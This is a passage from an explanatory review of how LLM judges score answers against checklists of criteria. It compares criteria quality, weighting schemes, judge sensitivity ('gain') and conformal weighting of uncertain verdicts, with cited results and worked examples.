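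When GPT-4o wrote the checklist after seeing eight sample answers, its accuracy rose to 66.8%, and further refinement raised it to 70.0% with equal weights. Half the sample answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o. Some of these checklists may have contained the correct solution and so worked partly as reference answers.

The quality of the criteria can matter much more than their weights. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 78.0% accuracy on RubricBench with human-audited criteria and equal weights. With model-generated criteria, its accuracy fell to 50.1%, about the same as guessing, and the best weighting method in the study raised it to only 51.5%. One reason may be missing criteria, which in effect have a weight of zero. In the study by Qian and colleagues, the better of two ways of generating criteria covered at most 57% of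 those that experts had listed.

How the verdicts are used also matters. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports that splitting an evaluation into parts failed when a formula added the parts back into one score, but helped when the parts were used to sort the answers into groups. Compared with a majority vote, the same small judge's scores lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points under one decision rule and raised it by 6.7 points under another, which let the judge overrule the majority only when specified evidence supported the change. The test seems to have had only 30 questions, so these differences amount to three answers and two answers, respectively.

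Fox and colleagues got a large gain from separate verdicts on each fact in clinical notes, where the checklist came from a transcript that contained everything the judge needed. Differences in the quality of the criteria and in the baselines therefore explain most of the apparent conflict, and the task explains some of the rest.

### Equal weights with unequal effects

Two criteria with the same weight in the formula can still affect the score by different amounts. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the average score the judge gives when an answer meets the criterion minus the average when it doesn't. The criterion's real influence is then

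effective weight = stated weight × gain

For yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, the same quantity that Lee and colleagues use to correct a judge's overall ratings. A perfect judge has a gain of 1. If the judge guesses, the gain is 0 and the weight in the formula has no effect.

In the question about France, again with α = 3, suppose the judge always recognises a heading and a friendly closing but is poor at checking facts. It accepts 80% of correct answers as correct, but also 40% of wrong ones. The gain for correctness is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which reduces its effective weight from 0.6 to 0.24. The plain, correct answer now scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 on average, and the polished, wrong one scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64. The correct answer would score higher only if α exceeded 5. Frequent detection failures on one criterion therefore have the same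 average effect as giving it too little weight.

Fan and colleagues measured gains for judges that return a confidence score instead of yes or no. With Mistral 7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3. So a criterion with a gain one standard deviation above the average had about two and a half times the influence of a criterion with a gain one standard deviation below it, although the formula weighted them equally.

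Fan and colleagues tried to correct the scores by rescaling them so that every criterion had the same gain, but the results got worse, even though they used the true labels, which a real user wouldn't have. The share of answer groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on a harder one. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random errors in the judge's scores on that criterion.

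Unequal gains can even help the judge, which ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the better answer met the criteria with higher gains, compared with 86.4% when the worse answer did. Fan and colleagues therefore keep the gains unchanged and limit extreme scores, so that no single criterion can decide the result. This raised the share of perfectly ranked groups from 75.3% to 77.2% on the first dataset and from 14.9% to 16.1% on the second. Replacing Mistral 7B with a newer and larger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, raised the share on the second dataset to 37.0% without any other change.

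The first dataset also comes with official importance weights. Using them instead of equal weights raised the share of perfectly ranked groups in four of ten comparisons, lowered it in four and made no difference in two. This test can't show whether some criteria deserve more weight than others, because its correct ranking is based only on how many criteria each answer meets.

### Discounting uncertain verdicts

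*Not All Criteria Matter* and *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* share several authors but use weights for different purposes. In ICW, the first paper's method, a weight represents how much a criterion matters to the user, while in the second paper's conformal weighting it represents how far to trust the judge's verdict on that criterion.

The judge answers the same question about a criterion in six different wordings. If all six replies agree, the verdict is probably stable, and if they split three to three, the judge may be guessing. The method then compares the split with about 2,000 earlier verdicts for which people or other trusted sources have supplied the right answer. For each earlier verdict, it records the distance between the share of "yes" replies and the truth, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weight of a new verdict, before the program rescales the weights to sum to 1,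 is

weight = (1 + number of earlier verdicts at least as far from the truth) / (1 + number of earlier verdicts)

Here we measure the new verdict's distance from the majority reply because the truth is unknown. The figures below are invented, apart from the assumed count of 1,999 earlier verdicts.

| Six replies | Distance from the majority reply | Earlier verdicts at least as far from the truth | Weight |
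|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 0 | 0 | 1,999 | 1.00 |
| 5 to 1 | 0.17 | 399 | 0.20 |
| 3 to 3 | 0.50 | 99 | 0.05 |

The method guarantees that the chance of a verdict being both correct and given a weight of 0.1 or less is at most 10%. The same rule applies to other weights, so the limit for 0.2 is 20%. The guarantee holds only if the earlier verdicts are representative of the new ones, which may stop being true during training as the model's answers change.

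Across three recent judges and five benchmarks, conformal weighting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points over equal weights. In training, it raised Qwen3 8B's Arena-Hard win rate from 61.9% to 76.5%. These gains are larger than those reported for ICW, but the judges differed, and neither paper compares the two methods.

Discounting doubtful verdicts may explain only part of the gains. The program calculates the weights separately for each answer, so two answers that pass and fail the same criteria can get different scores. For example, an answer with a firm pass and a doubtful failure scores higher than one with a doubtful pass and a firm failure. This makes the yes-or-no verdicts more like a graded scale, which could improve the ranking by itself.

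Agreement between wordings also doesn't prove a verdict is right. If the judge overlooks the same factual error all six times, the verdict still gets the full weight of 1.

### Important criteria are often hard to check

Weighting criteria by importance can conflict with weighting them by how reliably the judge scores them. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* gives the example of an anxious person who asks how to handle a job interview. One answer is warm and practical, and the other is correct but curt. The judge wrongly credits the curt answer with an empathetic tone, so it wins by four criteria to three. Giving the verdict on tone less weight shrinks that lead. But even ignoring tone would only produce a tie, and tone may be one of the things that matter most to an anxious person.

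Format and length are often easier to check than tone, helpfulness and factual accuracy. A system that weights checklist items only by how reliably they can be scored will therefore tend to give more weight to formatting, much like the judges that favoured style.

Multiplying the two kinds of weight doesn't solve the problem. In the question about France, ICW with α = 3 gives correctness a weight of 0.6 and each of the two extras a weight of 0.2. If the verdicts on correctness split five to one, as in the table, and those on the extras are unanimous, the products are 0.12, 0.2 and 0.2. After rescaling, correctness has a weight of only 0.23. Even if the judge identifies the correct answer, the polished but wrong one wins by 0.77 to 0.23.

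When a criterion is important but the verdict on it is doubtful, it makes more sense to improve the verdict than to lower the criterion's weight. A reference answer would be enough to check a fact such as the capital of France, but a person may have to judge tone.
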